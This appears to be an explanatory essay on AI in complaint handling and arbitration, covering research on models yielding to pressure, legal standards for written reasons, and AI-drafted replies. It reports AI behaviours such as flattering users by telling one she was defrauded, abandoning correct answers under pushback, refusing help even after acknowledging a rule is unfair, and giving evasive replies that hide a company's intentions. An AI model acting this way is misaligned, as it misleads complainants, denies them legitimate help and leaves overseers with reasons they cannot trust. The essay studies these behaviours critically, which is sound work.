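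The American Arbitration Association, a private organisation that runs arbitrations, has a system called the AI Arbitrator that lets the parties check its summaries of their case. The system was launched in 2025 for construction disputes between two parties that can be settled on documents alone, according to the association's *AI Arbitration Explained*. Under the association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), each side submits its arguments and evidence online. The AI summarises the claims, evidence, exhibits and legal authorities, and the parties can review and comment on the summaries. The AI then drafts an award with brief reasons, and a human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of it before signing.

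The law firm Dechert says the human arbitrator considers the summary and the parties' feedback before directing the AI to write its legal analysis and draft award, so a correction can reach the arbitrator before the award is drafted. The parties do not see the draft award, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*. Once the arbitrator signs, a party can ask only for corrections to clerical, typographical or calculation errors. A builder who doesn't notice that the summary omits an invoice may not get another chance to point it out.

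Playback checks only whether the system has understood the argument, which is the first condition of uptake. The arbitrator could still weigh an argument badly even if the summary were perfect. The association advertises savings of at least 35% in cost and up to 25% in time, but these figures don't show how often parties corrected a summary or whether their corrections changed the award.

Playback also depends on the complainant noticing what is missing. Companies in a construction dispute can pay $2,500 to file a claim, and many will have lawyers to check the summary. A frightened claimant reading a fluent account of her case on a phone may press "confirm" because it sounds right. She may not know that the date on the payslip matters more than anything else in the letter. Listing her points separately, beside the documents that support them, would help, as would asking the official to read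 her corrections as well as the revised summary. Accurate paraphrase makes people feel heard, so an agency could get excellent survey scores from playback even if it ignored the corrections.

### Complaints written with AI

Complainants use AI too, which can make intake easier or much harder. A chatbot can help someone who struggles with official letters find the relevant wage rule and state their argument clearly, but it can also stretch one good point to twelve pages.

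*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) describes 84 recent cases of surging demand on public services in 11 jurisdictions, from court claims to planning consultations. In 90% of the cases, requests had become longer or more complex, and in 60% there were more of them. Some submissions to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. Most cases involved ordinary people acting in good faith. The paper includes only surges that officials or reputable outside sources had attributed to AI, so the sample cannot show how common the problem is or how much of it AI caused.

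British councils describe the same trend. *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI* (Lewis, 2026) reports that Rhondda Cynon Taf council in Wales has noticed more complaints about social care that were probably written with AI. *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload* (Thomas, 2026) reports a growing "wave" of such messages at Newport council, also in Wales, which could obscure important issues. *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a *Guardian* report, cites an organisation of council lawyers as saying that most complaints are now ten times as long as before. The longest known ran to about 200 pages.

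AI-written complaints and requests can be unfocused or inaccurate as well as long. Guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner, who oversees freedom of information, describes AI-written requests that are "very long, repetitive and contain unrelated comments or misdirected demands", as quoted in Local Government Lawyer's *Information Commissioner publishes guidance for public bodies*. In *Using AI to write complaint letters?*, Couch-Friedman (2026), a columnist who takes up travellers' complaints, says she sees letters that cite invented laws and demand inflated compensation, and that companies often ignore them. One cruise passenger who regretted buying a $25,000 ring asked Claude about the purchase. By Couch-Friedman's account, Claude told her she was a victim of fraud and should dispute the charge at once. This looks like the tendency of models to side with the user, and it can leave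 a person with a worse complaint than they started with.

An official who has seen many such letters may stop reading closely and miss the decisive payslip on page 9 of a letter that cites a non-existent regulation on page 2. Public bodies are also under pressure to have AI do the reading. Governments introduced AI tools in response to 21 of the 84 surges that Schmitz and colleagues collected. Wiltshire Council is considering using AI to summarise long emails and draft first replies, while other bodies are setting word limits or requiring fixed forms, according to 凤凰网. One model may then expand the woman's three points into twelve pages, and another may condense those pages into "disputes overpayment, cites hardship".

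Word limits and forms make complaints quicker to read, but they can exclude people whose problem doesn't fit the boxes. The charity mySociety notes in *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) that public services have long used tedious procedures to limit demand, and warns that they may respond to AI by creating new versions of those obstacles. The passive complainants whom ServiceBench's agents already served badly would probably be among the people most easily put off.

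*Addressing the challenge of AI-generated complaints*, by the law firm CMS, suggests the gentler measure of asking complainants to clarify when the substance of their complaint is unclear. An agency could ask everyone which decision they want changed, what is wrong with it and which document shows this. Someone who sent twelve pages and someone who sent one angry sentence could both answer in a few lines, and the agency could keep the original letter on file for anyone who needs to check it.

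## Whether the decision changes when the argument does

If the payslip reaches whoever decides the woman's case, the agency still has to weigh it. A payslip showing that most of the money arrived on 2 April should reduce the debt from $1,840 to $310. Neither a payslip dated 28 March nor a third angry email with nothing attached should change the debt. A decision has selective sensitivity if sound arguments change it but unsound arguments, tone and persistence do not.

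An agency's appeal success rate doesn't show whether its AI responds to people's arguments. If 40% of appeals succeed, the AI may have granted the ones that deserved to succeed, or it may have chosen at random. Researchers need cases where they already know who is right, so they have mostly used exam questions, which come with an answer key.

### Good and bad challenges

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, took 300 multiple-choice questions from each of five collections, covering common sense, logic, medicine and academic subjects. Eight models from 2024 and 2025 answered them and gave their reasoning. For each model, the researchers picked questions on which another model had disagreed, and used the other model's answer as a challenge. When the first model was wrong, they took the challenge from a model that was right. The first model was right in about half of the cases,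 so roughly half of the challenges deserved to succeed. The bad arguments were mistakes that models had actually made, rather than arguments written to deceive.

The challenge came in six forms. Three were formal requests to assess a piece of reasoning. The full rebuttal contained all of the other model's reasoning, the truncated one left out half of the sentences, and the answer-only one gave just a letter. The other three were casual: "Are you sure? I think the answer is C", "The answer should be C", and a short remark about where the two lines of reasoning diverged. For comparison, the researchers also showed each model the question with both answers side by side and asked it to choose the more accurate one.

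They then calculated three persuasion rates:

> F = 100 × P(final answer = challenger's answer)
>
> F_c = 100 × P(final answer = challenger's answer, given that the first answer was right)
>
> F_i = 100 × P(final answer = challenger's answer, given that the first answer was wrong)

When GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, faced a full rebuttal, it gave way in 36.2% of all cases (F), 23.5% of cases where it should have held firm (F_c), and 49.0% of cases where it should have given way (F_i).

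Subtracting F_c from F_i gives a simple measure of selective sensitivity. A model that never changes its answer scores 0, as does one that always changes it. A model that accepts every correct challenge and no incorrect ones scores 100. Kim and Khashabi call this gap the correction rate and report it only as an average for each form of challenge, so the single-model gaps here were calculated for this reference. For GPT-4.1 and the full rebuttal, the gap is 49.0 − 23.5 = 25.5 points. The model could tell good rebuttals from bad ones to some extent, but it rejected about half of the good ones. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B did far worse with "The answer should be C". It accepted the user's answer 97.8% of the time when the user was right and 97.5% when the user was wrong, a gap of 0.3 points.

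The table gives the averages for all eight models, in percent. (Rounding makes some of the gaps differ slightly from a subtraction.)

| Form of challenge | Gave way overall (F) | Gave way to a wrong answer (F_c) | Gave way to a right answer (F_i) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rebuttal | 56.1 | 45.2 | 66.4 | 21.1 |
| Truncated rebuttal | 43.3 | 34.3 | 51.9 | 17.6 |
| Answer only | 24.1 | 16.4 | 31.7 | 15.2 |
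| "Are you sure? I think..." | 53.8 | 42.5 | 64.5 | 22.0 |
| Remark on where they differ | 48.6 | 38.1 | 58.8 | 20.8 |
| "The answer should be..." | 84.5 | 75.7 | 92.9 | 17.1 |
| Side-by-side comparison | 43.6 | 31.1 | 55.7 | 24.6 |

### Answering back, or comparing two positions

Seven of the eight models accepted an argument more often when a user made it in a full rebuttal than when it appeared in a side-by-side comparison. Llama-3.3-70B accepted 80.3% of incorrect rebuttals from a user, but chose the incorrect answer only 43.4% of the time when it compared the two answers. GPT-4o mini was the exception and accepted the argument less often from the user.

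Kim and Khashabi recommend that anyone who wants to correct a model start a new session and ask it to compare the answers. Their averages support this, with a gap of 24.6 points for comparison and 21.1 for the full rebuttal, but the whole advantage comes from two of the Llama models. Side-by-side comparison widens the gap from 11.3 to 26.3 points for Llama-3.3-70B and from 22.4 to 35.8 for Llama-4-Scout. For the other six models, the average gap hardly changes. GPT-4.1 accepted fewer rebuttals of both kinds when it compared them, and told them apart about as well as before.

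An appeal is a kind of follow-up, and models give way more easily when they answer it in the same conversation in which they decided the claim. An agency could instead start a new session and present the decision and the appeal as two unlabelled positions. This takes little extra work, though it may make some models firmer without helping them judge appeals more accurately.

A challenge can also make models reverse a judgement they would otherwise repeat. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini choose the better of two replies to each of 100 prompts. The models hardly changed their choices when asked again or neutrally invited to reconsider. When the researchers argued for the other reply, the models reversed 49% of their choices, and the researchers counted 64% of those reversals as harmful. Saying that experts disagreed worked better than giving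 reasons.

In another version, the researchers decided which reply to argue for without regard to the model's own choice. The models changed 19.4% of their choices, but showed no overall shift towards the reply the researchers had argued for. They may have been reacting more to being challenged than to the content of the challenge. An agency that checked for consistency by running each case twice would get reassuring results and miss this problem.

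### Long arguments and blunt remarks

Formal rebuttals succeeded more often when they contained more reasoning, whether or not they were correct. Giving the full reasoning instead of only the answer's letter raised acceptance of right answers from 31.7% to 66.4%, and of wrong answers from 16.4% to 45.2%. Reasoning helped right answers a little more than wrong ones, but wrong answers with full reasoning were still accepted more often than right answers with none.

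The models did respond somewhat to the quality of the arguments. Kim and Khashabi had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, score both arguments in 319 pairs on a 25-point scale. On average, the rebuttal scored 0.89 points higher when the model gave way, and the model's original reasoning scored 2.58 points higher when it held firm. Someone who can produce long, competent-looking reasoning still has an advantage, and a chatbot can now produce it for anyone. The woman with the debt might do worse by sending her payslip with "see attached" than by sending a long argument, even though the payslip is better evidence. This is a guess, because the experiments did not include documents.

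The researchers also report that casual remarks persuade models more readily than formal criticism, but their averages support a narrower claim. Only one casual remark, "The answer should be C", beat the full rebuttal, though it did so by a wide margin. The contrast with the formal answer-only challenge is even larger: both give a letter and no reasons, but the casual remark succeeded 84.5% of the time and the formal challenge 24.1%. Tone was not the only difference, because the formal version also told the model to consider its earlier analysis and reply with only a letter. A model may also have read the blunt remark as an instruction. The blunt remark changed many more answers, but its gap was one of the smallest in the table, so it didn't make the model any better at choosing which answers to change.

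Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, used a control that helps to separate the effect of an argument's content from the effect of supplying any argument at all. Five models answered 30 controversial questions about history, politics and religion, first without arguments and then with a few arguments for one side. When asked directly for a yes or no, Llama 3.3 70B answered yes to 10% of the questions without arguments and to 43% with the arguments supplied as a block of text. When the researcher replaced these with arguments from a different question on a similar subject, the figure fell to about 7%. The other models showed similar drops in most settings.

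The swapped text is close to a placebo argument, which has the length, tone and form of an argument but no bearing on the outcome. A model that passes this control is at least responding to what the text is about. But a political argument about the wrong topic is easy to recognise as irrelevant. A payslip for the wrong year would be a harder test, because it looks like the kind of document that could change the debt. An argument can also be relevant without being sound, and in the main experiment the models readily shifted after reading just one side.

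### When a second look helps

Giving way to some bad challenges may be tolerable if the model also corrects enough of its own mistakes. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a formula for the balance. Let a be the share of answers that were right at first, c the share of wrong answers that a challenge corrects, and k the share of right answers that the model abandons:

> change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k

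Challenges improve accuracy only when a, the share of first decisions that are right, is below c / (c + k), where c is the share of wrong decisions that challenges correct and k is the share of right decisions that they overturn. With GPT-4.1's rates for the full rebuttal, c is 49.0% and k is 23.5%, so the break-even point is about 68%. If 90% of first decisions were right and all were challenged, the share of right decisions would fall by about 16 percentage points. These figures are not estimates for a real agency, because they come from exam questions on which models disagreed. People with a wrong decision are also more likely to appeal, which lowers a among the appeals. But the formula shows how an appeals process can correct half of the mistakes brought to it and still make decisions less accurate overall.

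Lee tested four small open models with the challenge "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and varied how much they could write before giving a final answer. With a limit of 96 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones, so its accuracy fell by 1.3 points. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and abandoned 13.6%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. A system that makes a model return a decision code at once could therefore lose many corrections the model could have made.

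That challenge gave no reasons, so the improvement came from the model rechecking the question, not from anything the user argued. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that on factual questions with short answers, challenges of this kind made correct answers wrong and did not correct wrong ones. Perhaps rechecking a logic puzzle can reveal a mistake, while rechecking a half-remembered date usually can't. Many grievances also depend on facts that the model can't recover by reconsidering. For example, if it never received the payslip, it can't work out when the wages arrived.

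### Teaching a model when to give way

Training a model only to resist pressure can make it stubborn. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) tried to teach models both when to hold firm and when to give way. They had two models debate trivia questions, generated several possible replies at each turn, and scored each reply by how many correct answers it led to. Then they trained models on equal numbers of examples where it was better to hold firm and where it was better to give way.

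Before this training, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1% when it was asked whether it was sure. After balanced training, accuracy stayed at about 73%. Training on resistance alone also stopped the drop, but accuracy was about 44% both before and after the question and varied widely between training runs. On a test where half of the challenges were correct, the balanced versions of three models averaged 63.9%, compared with 48.9% for the originals.

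The researchers also looked at what made a trained model change its answer. Mostly, it switched when it rated the challenger's answer as more probable than its own. That works well for trivia, where a large model has some idea of the answer, but less well for grievances. A model has no prior knowledge of when one woman's wages reached her bank, and the most ordinary account of her case may be the wrong one.

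*When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) comes closer to comparing evidence, such as a payslip, with pressure, such as an angry email. On 800 clinical questions, models received valid clinical evidence after a wrong answer and pressure without evidence after a right one. Models that accepted the evidence more readily also tended to be less stable under pressure, and training models to be firm could make them harder to correct. Lee found an extreme version of this trade-off by directly altering Qwen3-4B's internal activity. One adjustment completely stopped the model from abandoning right answers, but reduced its corrections of wrong ones from 13.8% to 1.5%. The model had no room to reason in that experiment, which may have made it harder to separate resisting pressure from refusing correction.

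An agency buying a model advertised as resistant to manipulation should ask how often the model accepts valid corrections. A model that rarely gives in to manipulation may simply be ignoring complainants.

### Recognising the reason and refusing anyway

Sometimes a model discusses exactly why a rule should not apply to someone and then applies it. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar studied this in *Blind Refusal* (2026), using 1,290 invented requests for help getting around a rule. In the control cases, the rule was fair and properly applied. In the rest, the body that made the rule had no authority to do so, the rule was absurd or unfair, officials had applied it unfairly (retroactively, for example), or the person had a compelling reason for an exception. Automated checks removed any of these where a reasonable person might defend the rule.

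The researchers tested 18 model configurations, including versions of Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1. Another model labelled separately whether each reply gave usable help and whether it engaged with the reason the rule might not deserve compliance. Saying "I understand this is frustrating" did not count as engagement. Alnasser and colleagues similarly separated apologies from changed claims.

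When the rule was defective, the models engaged with the person's reason in 57.5% of replies but helped in only 24.6%. When the rule was sound, they engaged in 4.5% and helped in 4.2%. In the defective cases, 56.5% of refusals engaged with the reason. These figures imply that, in the defective cases overall, models helped in about 26% of the replies that engaged with the reason and about 23% of those that did not, so a person whose reason the model discussed was hardly more likely to get help.

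That comparison pools very different models, and the link could be stronger within some of them. The labelling model also labelled replies as engaging with the user's argument more often than human reviewers did. A refusal could also be right, because these users wanted to break a rule. Many requests called for information that might be dangerous in itself, although the models still refused 59.6% of the rest. The researchers deliberately left out people who wanted help writing a complaint, and models might treat them better. The study still shows that current models can discuss a person's reason in detail with little connection between that discussion and what they then do, but it doesn't show how often a complaints system would fail in this way.

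Grok 4 helped in 58.0% of the cases with a defective rule, while no GPT-5.4 model reached 11%. But Grok 4 also helped in 33.5% of the cases with a sound rule. The gap of 24.5 points, which shows how well it distinguished defective rules from sound ones, was only slightly above the overall gap of 20.3.

### The same case in different words

Selective sensitivity also requires a decision to stay the same when only the wording changes. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) tested this in medicine by changing a patient's gender or the style of the language but not the clinical content. Models changed their treatment recommendations more than clinicians did. If models that decide grievances behave similarly, two people with the same payslip could owe different amounts because one writes hesitantly.

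Clinicians' decisions, unlike the models', shifted when a model had rewritten the case, for instance as a summary. So an official who reviews cases from AI summaries may be influenced less by the complainant's writing and more by the summariser's.

A person's background can also affect the decision. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) had 20 models play jurors with various ideological profiles in controversial criminal cases. The defendants' courtroom statements varied in emotional appeal and in how they rebutted the charge. Across 432,000 decisions, whether the juror's background matched the defendant's had a stronger effect than any other single factor, and jurors were generally harsher towards defendants unlike themselves. This is weak evidence about a model that an agency asks to be neutral, since these models were told to play people with political leanings. It is more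 of a warning against giving a persona to a model that makes decisions.

### A right result from poorly weighed arguments

A system can reach the right outcome and still misjudge most of the arguments. In *DRAssist*, Pawar, Apte and colleagues (2025) had three small models assess 104 Indian motor insurance disputes and 351 disputes over internet domain names, all already decided. The models read structured summaries that left out the decisions. In one version, they only named the stronger party. In another, they first rated every argument from both sides as strong or weak.

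Rating the arguments first helped with the insurance disputes. A majority vote of the three models then picked the real winner 80% of the time, compared with 67% when they named the stronger party directly and 66% for always picking the customer. But the same vote rated individual arguments correctly only 59% of the time, compared with 56% for giving every argument the more common rating. In the domain name disputes, the models rated arguments fairly well, at 70% compared with 54% for the more common rating, but did little better at picking the winner than always choosing the complainant. When Mistral 7B named the stronger party directly, it chose the complainant in all but two of the 351 disputes.

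The scores for rating arguments are less reliable than those for picking winners, because GPT-4o mini, one of the three models tested, produced the answer key for arguments. It read each full decision and worked out which arguments the judge had accepted. The summaries came from documents that the judges wrote after deciding the cases, which may have made the winner easier to guess. Some failures began with errors in the summaries. In one dispute, the summary credited the insurance company with an argument that helped the customer, the model rated it weak, and the company lost a case it should have won.

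An AI may take up one argument and ignore another, so correctly predicting which appeals succeed doesn't show that it took up any particular argument. An agency's model could agree with experienced officials on 80% of appeals while relying mostly on the type of case and hardly using what the complainant wrote.

### Whether a judge should ignore sympathy

Whether a decision responds to the right arguments depends on which arguments are legally relevant. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students in an earlier version of the experiment had behaved the same way, while professional judges had responded to sympathy and felt less bound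 by precedent.

The researchers then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges, for example by telling it to consider sympathy. It sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant, according to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Claude drafted and the researchers lightly edited.

If a defendant's character has no legal bearing on an appeal, a judge who ignores it is doing the job properly, and one who is moved by it treats less likeable defendants unfairly. So GPT-4o was not merely performing listening when it set the facts aside. It also gave a ground for doing so that a lawyer could dispute, whereas the woman who received the third reply was given none.

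Human judges do not always depart from the rules out of compassion. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes a follow-up, which Posner presented in an April 2026 lecture, about which state's law should govern a case. The AI models applied the rules without a mistake, while human judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong. The original experiment with human judges concerned a car accident. The judges followed a clear rule about 77% of the time and an open-ended standard less than half the time, and sympathy for either side had no detectable effect on them.

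The objection is weaker where the law itself calls for judgement. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. People balanced legal rules against the justice of the particular case. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told to decide by what was just. Asking the models to consider sympathy made them somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than people. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may balance the two better.

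The woman's case needs both kinds of reasoning. Her fear of losing the flat is irrelevant to whether her wages belong in March or April, and a model would be wrong to move them because of it. It does matter for repayment, because the agency's rules allow it to reduce or spread payments that would make someone lose their home. The rules don't specify by how much, so somebody has to weigh the risk to her against the money owed. A model told to apply the rules strictly may give that risk too little weight, and one told to be fair may overlook the month in which her wages arrived.

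## What written reasons can and cannot show

The woman with the $1,840 debt cannot see whether anyone weighed her payslip. She gets a letter, and if she took the agency to court, a judge would work mostly from that letter and the agency's file. Judges had this problem long before language models existed. They cannot observe officials' thinking, so they rely mostly on the written reasons to tell whether an official considered a case or merely wrote that they had.

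### "Heard and thought"

Many of the American cases concern immigration. An immigration judge decides whether someone must leave the country, the Board of Immigration Appeals hears the first appeal, and a federal appeals court can then review the Board's decision. A much-quoted test comes from the Fifth Circuit's *Osuchukwu v. I.N.S.* (1984). Fidelis Osuchukwu, who faced deportation after convictions for theft and fraud, complained that the Board had not meaningfully considered the hardship to his American wife and their son. The court held that the Board need not write at length about every argument, but must explain itself well enough for a court to see that it "has heard and thought and not merely reacted". The Board had answered that his wife was apparently healthy and could support herself and the child, and that her family might help them emotionally. The court let that finding stand,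 and Osuchukwu lost.

The same test helped a Brazilian woman, Leiliane Marciano, in the Fifth Circuit's *Marciano v. Bondi* (2025). She wanted to reopen a 2005 deportation order. She argued that nobody had properly told her about the hearing, and that a law protecting victims of domestic violence excused her late request because of extraordinary circumstances or extreme hardship to her child. The immigration judge did not believe the first argument, since records showed that an interpreter had told her the hearing date in Portuguese. The judge then rejected her "claims", in the plural, without discussing the second argument, and the Board agreed in one sentence. The Fifth Circuit sent the second claim back because the immigration court had "failed to show its work", but gave no view on whether she should win.

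A missing answer is the easiest failure to detect. In one case, the Board never ruled on a motion, and the Fifth Circuit refused to assume that the Board had denied it on formal grounds when the Board had "dispensed altogether with the formality of issuing a ruling".

Other courts look for gaps between the reasons and the evidence. The First Circuit expects a fuller explanation when the record suggests strong arguments that the agency has not considered. In September, the Ninth Circuit (2026) repeated that an agency need not discuss every piece of evidence, but that a court must send a case back if there is any indication that the Board did not consider all of it. One example, from the Ninth Circuit's earlier decision in *Cole v. Holder* (2011), is a failure to mention evidence that could decide the case. A refusal that never mentioned the payslip would be clearly open to challenge on this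 ground.

These courts review the agency's explanation, not whether its decision was right. The Eleventh Circuit says explicitly that this part of its review covers only whether the Board considered the issues and adequately explained its reasoning. A wrong decision can pass this test if it is well explained, though the person may have other grounds for challenging it.

### Grappling with the argument

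In *Canada c. Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada called reasons the "primary mechanism by which decision makers demonstrate that they have actually listened". An official who fails to "meaningfully grapple with key issues or central arguments" gives a court cause to doubt whether they were alert to the case. But officials don't have to answer every point, which the Court thought would paralyse them. Their reasons must also reflect the stakes, so a decision that threatens someone's livelihood needs a fuller justification than a trivial one.

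The same judgment criticises officials who repeat the words of the statute, sum up the arguments and then simply announce a result, in a passage reproduced in caselaw.ninja's *Reasonableness Review*. A judge can rarely tell from such reasons why the official decided as they did. The third reply to the woman was similar, restating her three arguments and then announcing that she still owed $1,840. Canadian Lawyer's *The new grappling game of administrative law* concludes that an official can no longer just mention an argument and move on. It cites *Ahmed v. Canada* (2020), where a judge overturned a decision because the official had not grappled with an academic's opinion that the applicant would be at risk in Sudan.

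A court also may not fill gaps in a tribunal's reasons. In *Mason v. Canada*, a man argued that the tribunal's reading of the law was absurd because it could lead to deportation for any violent act, even a schoolyard fight. The tribunal had not responded to this argument, but an appeal court treated its decision as an implicit answer. According to Mondaq's *Reasonableness prevails but it's starting to look like correctness*, the Supreme Court rejected this approach because a reviewing court must look only at the reasons the tribunal gave.

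Visa refusals have tested these principles. Officers handle very large numbers of applications and often refuse them in a few standard sentences. In *Patel v. Canada* (2020), the Federal Court accepted that visa offices were under great pressure but held that they still had to respond to the facts in front of them. Canada's immigration department also uses Chinook, a spreadsheet-based tool that displays many applications together and can generate standard refusal notes for officers to edit. The department says Chinook contains no AI and makes no decisions.

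An applicant in *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023) objected to the use of Chinook, which he described as AI. The judge found that an officer had made the decision, and held that the court should ask whether the decision was reasonable on the record, whether or not AI had helped to assemble the input. That rule is sensible if the written reasons are good evidence of how the officer decided, but it gives an applicant little help if a program can produce reasonable-looking reasons for any decision.

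### Seven hundred pages in 43 minutes

Australian courts have asked whether officials gave a case "proper, genuine and realistic consideration". Donnelly (2018), in *Failure to Give Proper, Genuine and Realistic Consideration to the Merits*, traces the phrase to *Khan*, a 1987 judgment that also required officials to be ready to depart from a policy where the case called for it.

Donnelly's main subject is *Carrascalao* (2017), where the evidence was how quickly the minister made his decisions. At 4.15 pm one day in December 2016, a court set aside the immigration minister's decisions to cancel two men's visas and ordered their release. That evening, about 370 pages on one man and 330 on the other reached the minister's office, at 7.37 and 7.43. The minister cancelled one visa again at 8.18 and the other at 8.25. The Federal Court found that about 43 minutes was too short for the "active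 intellectual process" the law required, and set aside both new decisions.

In his written reasons in that case, the minister said he had considered one man's representations. The man called this lip service, but the court was not persuaded, partly because his lawyers had sent a fairly small amount of material and the minister was entitled to rely on his department's summary of it. Donnelly thinks this is inconsistent, since a court that has found the minister had too little time to read the whole file can hardly know that he considered one part of it. The criticism seems fair, because the minister could not have read everything in the time he had, and his statement could not establish which pages he had read.

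Time is only a rough guide. In 2019 another man, Chetcuti, told the Federal Court of Australia that the minister had spent no more than 11 minutes on his case. A year later he challenged a decision that had taken about an hour, and the court dismissed the challenge despite a number of errors in the minister's reasons. Courts have also found failures without relying on how long a decision took. In *CRNL v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs* (2023), the Federal Court allowed an appeal where a tribunal had identified the relevant considerations but had not weighed them.

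In *Plaintiff M1/2021 v Minister for Home Affairs* (2022), the High Court of Australia held that the official had to "read, identify, understand and evaluate" what the plaintiff had written. He had lost his visa after a prison sentence for assault, and wrote that he would be killed if Australia returned him to South Sudan. The official left that question for a separate application for a protection visa. The court accepted this because the official had understood the claim and had a reason for not deciding it there.

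The court in that case also warned that older phrases such as "proper, genuine and realistic consideration" can become "a kind of general warrant", allowing a judge who dislikes a decision to find that nobody properly considered it. Aisles' *Plaintiff Seeks Revocation of Decision to Cancel Visa* links this warning to an earlier judgment, *Ayoub* (2015). The worry is reasonable, since whether someone thought hard enough is a vague question. But the more a court avoids that question, the more it has to rely on what the official wrote.

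### When specific reasons become cheap

Most of these tests assume that specific reasons are hard to write without reading the file. A clerk's accurate restatement was once good evidence of reading for the same reason. An official who had not opened a file could easily write that they had "considered all the evidence", but could hardly write a convincing paragraph about why a particular payslip did not help.

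A version of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much this inference depends on who writes the letter:

> odds after reading = odds before × P(specific letter, if someone considered the file) / P(specific letter, if nobody did)

Suppose, with invented figures, that officials who consider a file write a specific letter 80% of the time, and officials who don't consider it write one 10% of the time. If there was a 50% chance that someone considered the woman's file, a specific letter raises that chance to 89%, and a vague one lowers it to 18%. Now suppose that a language model writes every letter from the complaint and the final sum, and that 95% of its letters are specific whatever the official did. The chance then stays at 50% whether the letter is specific or vague.

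This can happen without the model deceiving anyone. It only has to be good at the task the agency gives it, which is writing a letter that addresses each of the complainant's points.

Leiliane Marciano won a new decision because the immigration judge had not answered her claim about the hardship to her child. If the judge had used a drafting model instructed to address every claim, the decision would probably have included a polished paragraph on why that hardship was not extreme enough. The appeals court would then have had much less reason to send the case back, even though the judge had given the claim no more thought.

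Speed also becomes harder to interpret, because a model can process 700 pages in well under 43 minutes, and so a quick decision is no sign of neglect. But an official who approves a model's draft still needs time to read, and software can record how long the draft and each attachment were open.

An agency's findings are better evidence of consideration than its account of what the woman argued, because findings are harder to produce from her letter alone. A model can copy the date on the payslip and the reference number of the phone call from her letter, but it cannot get the employer's payment record from there. If the agency replies that the money reached her bank on 28 March and encloses the record, either somebody or something has looked beyond her letter, or the reply contains an invented fact that her bank statement will disprove.

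### Polite replies with little in them

Research on complaint replies supports this distinction between repeating a complaint and reporting what the organisation did about it. *Human or/and GenAI* (Feng, 2025) compared human managers' replies to customer complaints with replies by ChatGPT and, in one study, Google's Gemini. The AI replies were more consistent and more positive in tone, but they lacked concreteness, especially when customers complained about how a business had handled something.

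This can be consistent with the claim that AI makes specific replies easy to write, because a model answering an online review often has only the review to go on. It can mention the cold soup and the 40-minute wait, but it has no information about why the kitchen was slow or what the manager has changed. Feng's experiments also measured whether replies made readers more willing to buy from the business, not whether anyone had investigated the complaint. A model with access to the business's records could supply more concrete details, and those details might be true.

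Sometimes a company wants its reply to a complaint to say nothing of substance. In *Tackling tricky complaints*, Lan, Luo and colleagues (2026) study complaints that staff must answer even though they know the company does not intend to fix the problem. Their example is Dongqiudi, a Chinese football app whose users kept asking for a night mode. Customer service staff knew the company did not intend to add one, but they typically thanked users for the suggestion and promised to pass it on and consider it for future versions. Lan and colleagues call this evasive hiding. When other users complained about recommendations unrelated to football, the company explained that it had broadened its content to attract more people. They call this rationalised hiding, which means giving a justification for doing nothing.

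In three experiments with 820 participants, people were more willing to forgive a company for an evasive reply when it came from an AI, and for a rationalised reply when it came from a human. The researchers expected this because people attribute fewer bad motives to a machine, and because a person who admits that they cannot help seems to lose something by being honest, while the same admission from an AI seems programmed.

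A company that wants to avoid the issue can take advantage of both results by letting the chatbot make vague promises and leaving the excuses to staff. The experiments measured forgiveness, so they do not show how often companies hide their intentions. But they show that people react differently to an empty reply depending on who delivers it, even when the company's intentions are the same.

### Arguments for relying on reasons anyway

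Written reasons were never very good evidence that a human decision-maker had considered a person's arguments. Visa officers pasted standard sentences long before they had language models, and the Board of Immigration Appeals dismissed Marciano's appeal in a single sentence. Large organisations have also long employed people to write careful letters about decisions that somebody else made. Someone who used to get a form letter may lose nothing when a tailored one replaces it. But boilerplate gave complainants something to challenge. Under the Canadian approach, a generic refusal of a detailed application is weak on its face, and the same neglect is harder to detect when the refusal is fluent and specific.

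Specific reasons make mistakes easier to find, whoever wrote them and for whatever purpose. The warm form letter gives the woman nothing to dispute. If the agency writes that her wages arrived on 28 March, she can send a bank statement showing 2 April. Her appeal is the same whether an official believed the date or a model made it up.

This is a strong argument for requiring specific reasons, but relying on them shifts the checking from the agency to the complainant. Many people will not appeal, especially if the letter sounds as if it addresses everything they said. A model can also produce a new reason whenever someone refutes the old one. The *Mason* rule limits this in court, where the agency has to stand by the reasons it gave, but a complaints department that writes a new letter after every email has no such limit. And exposing a mistake helps only if someone with the power to change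 the outcome can correct it.

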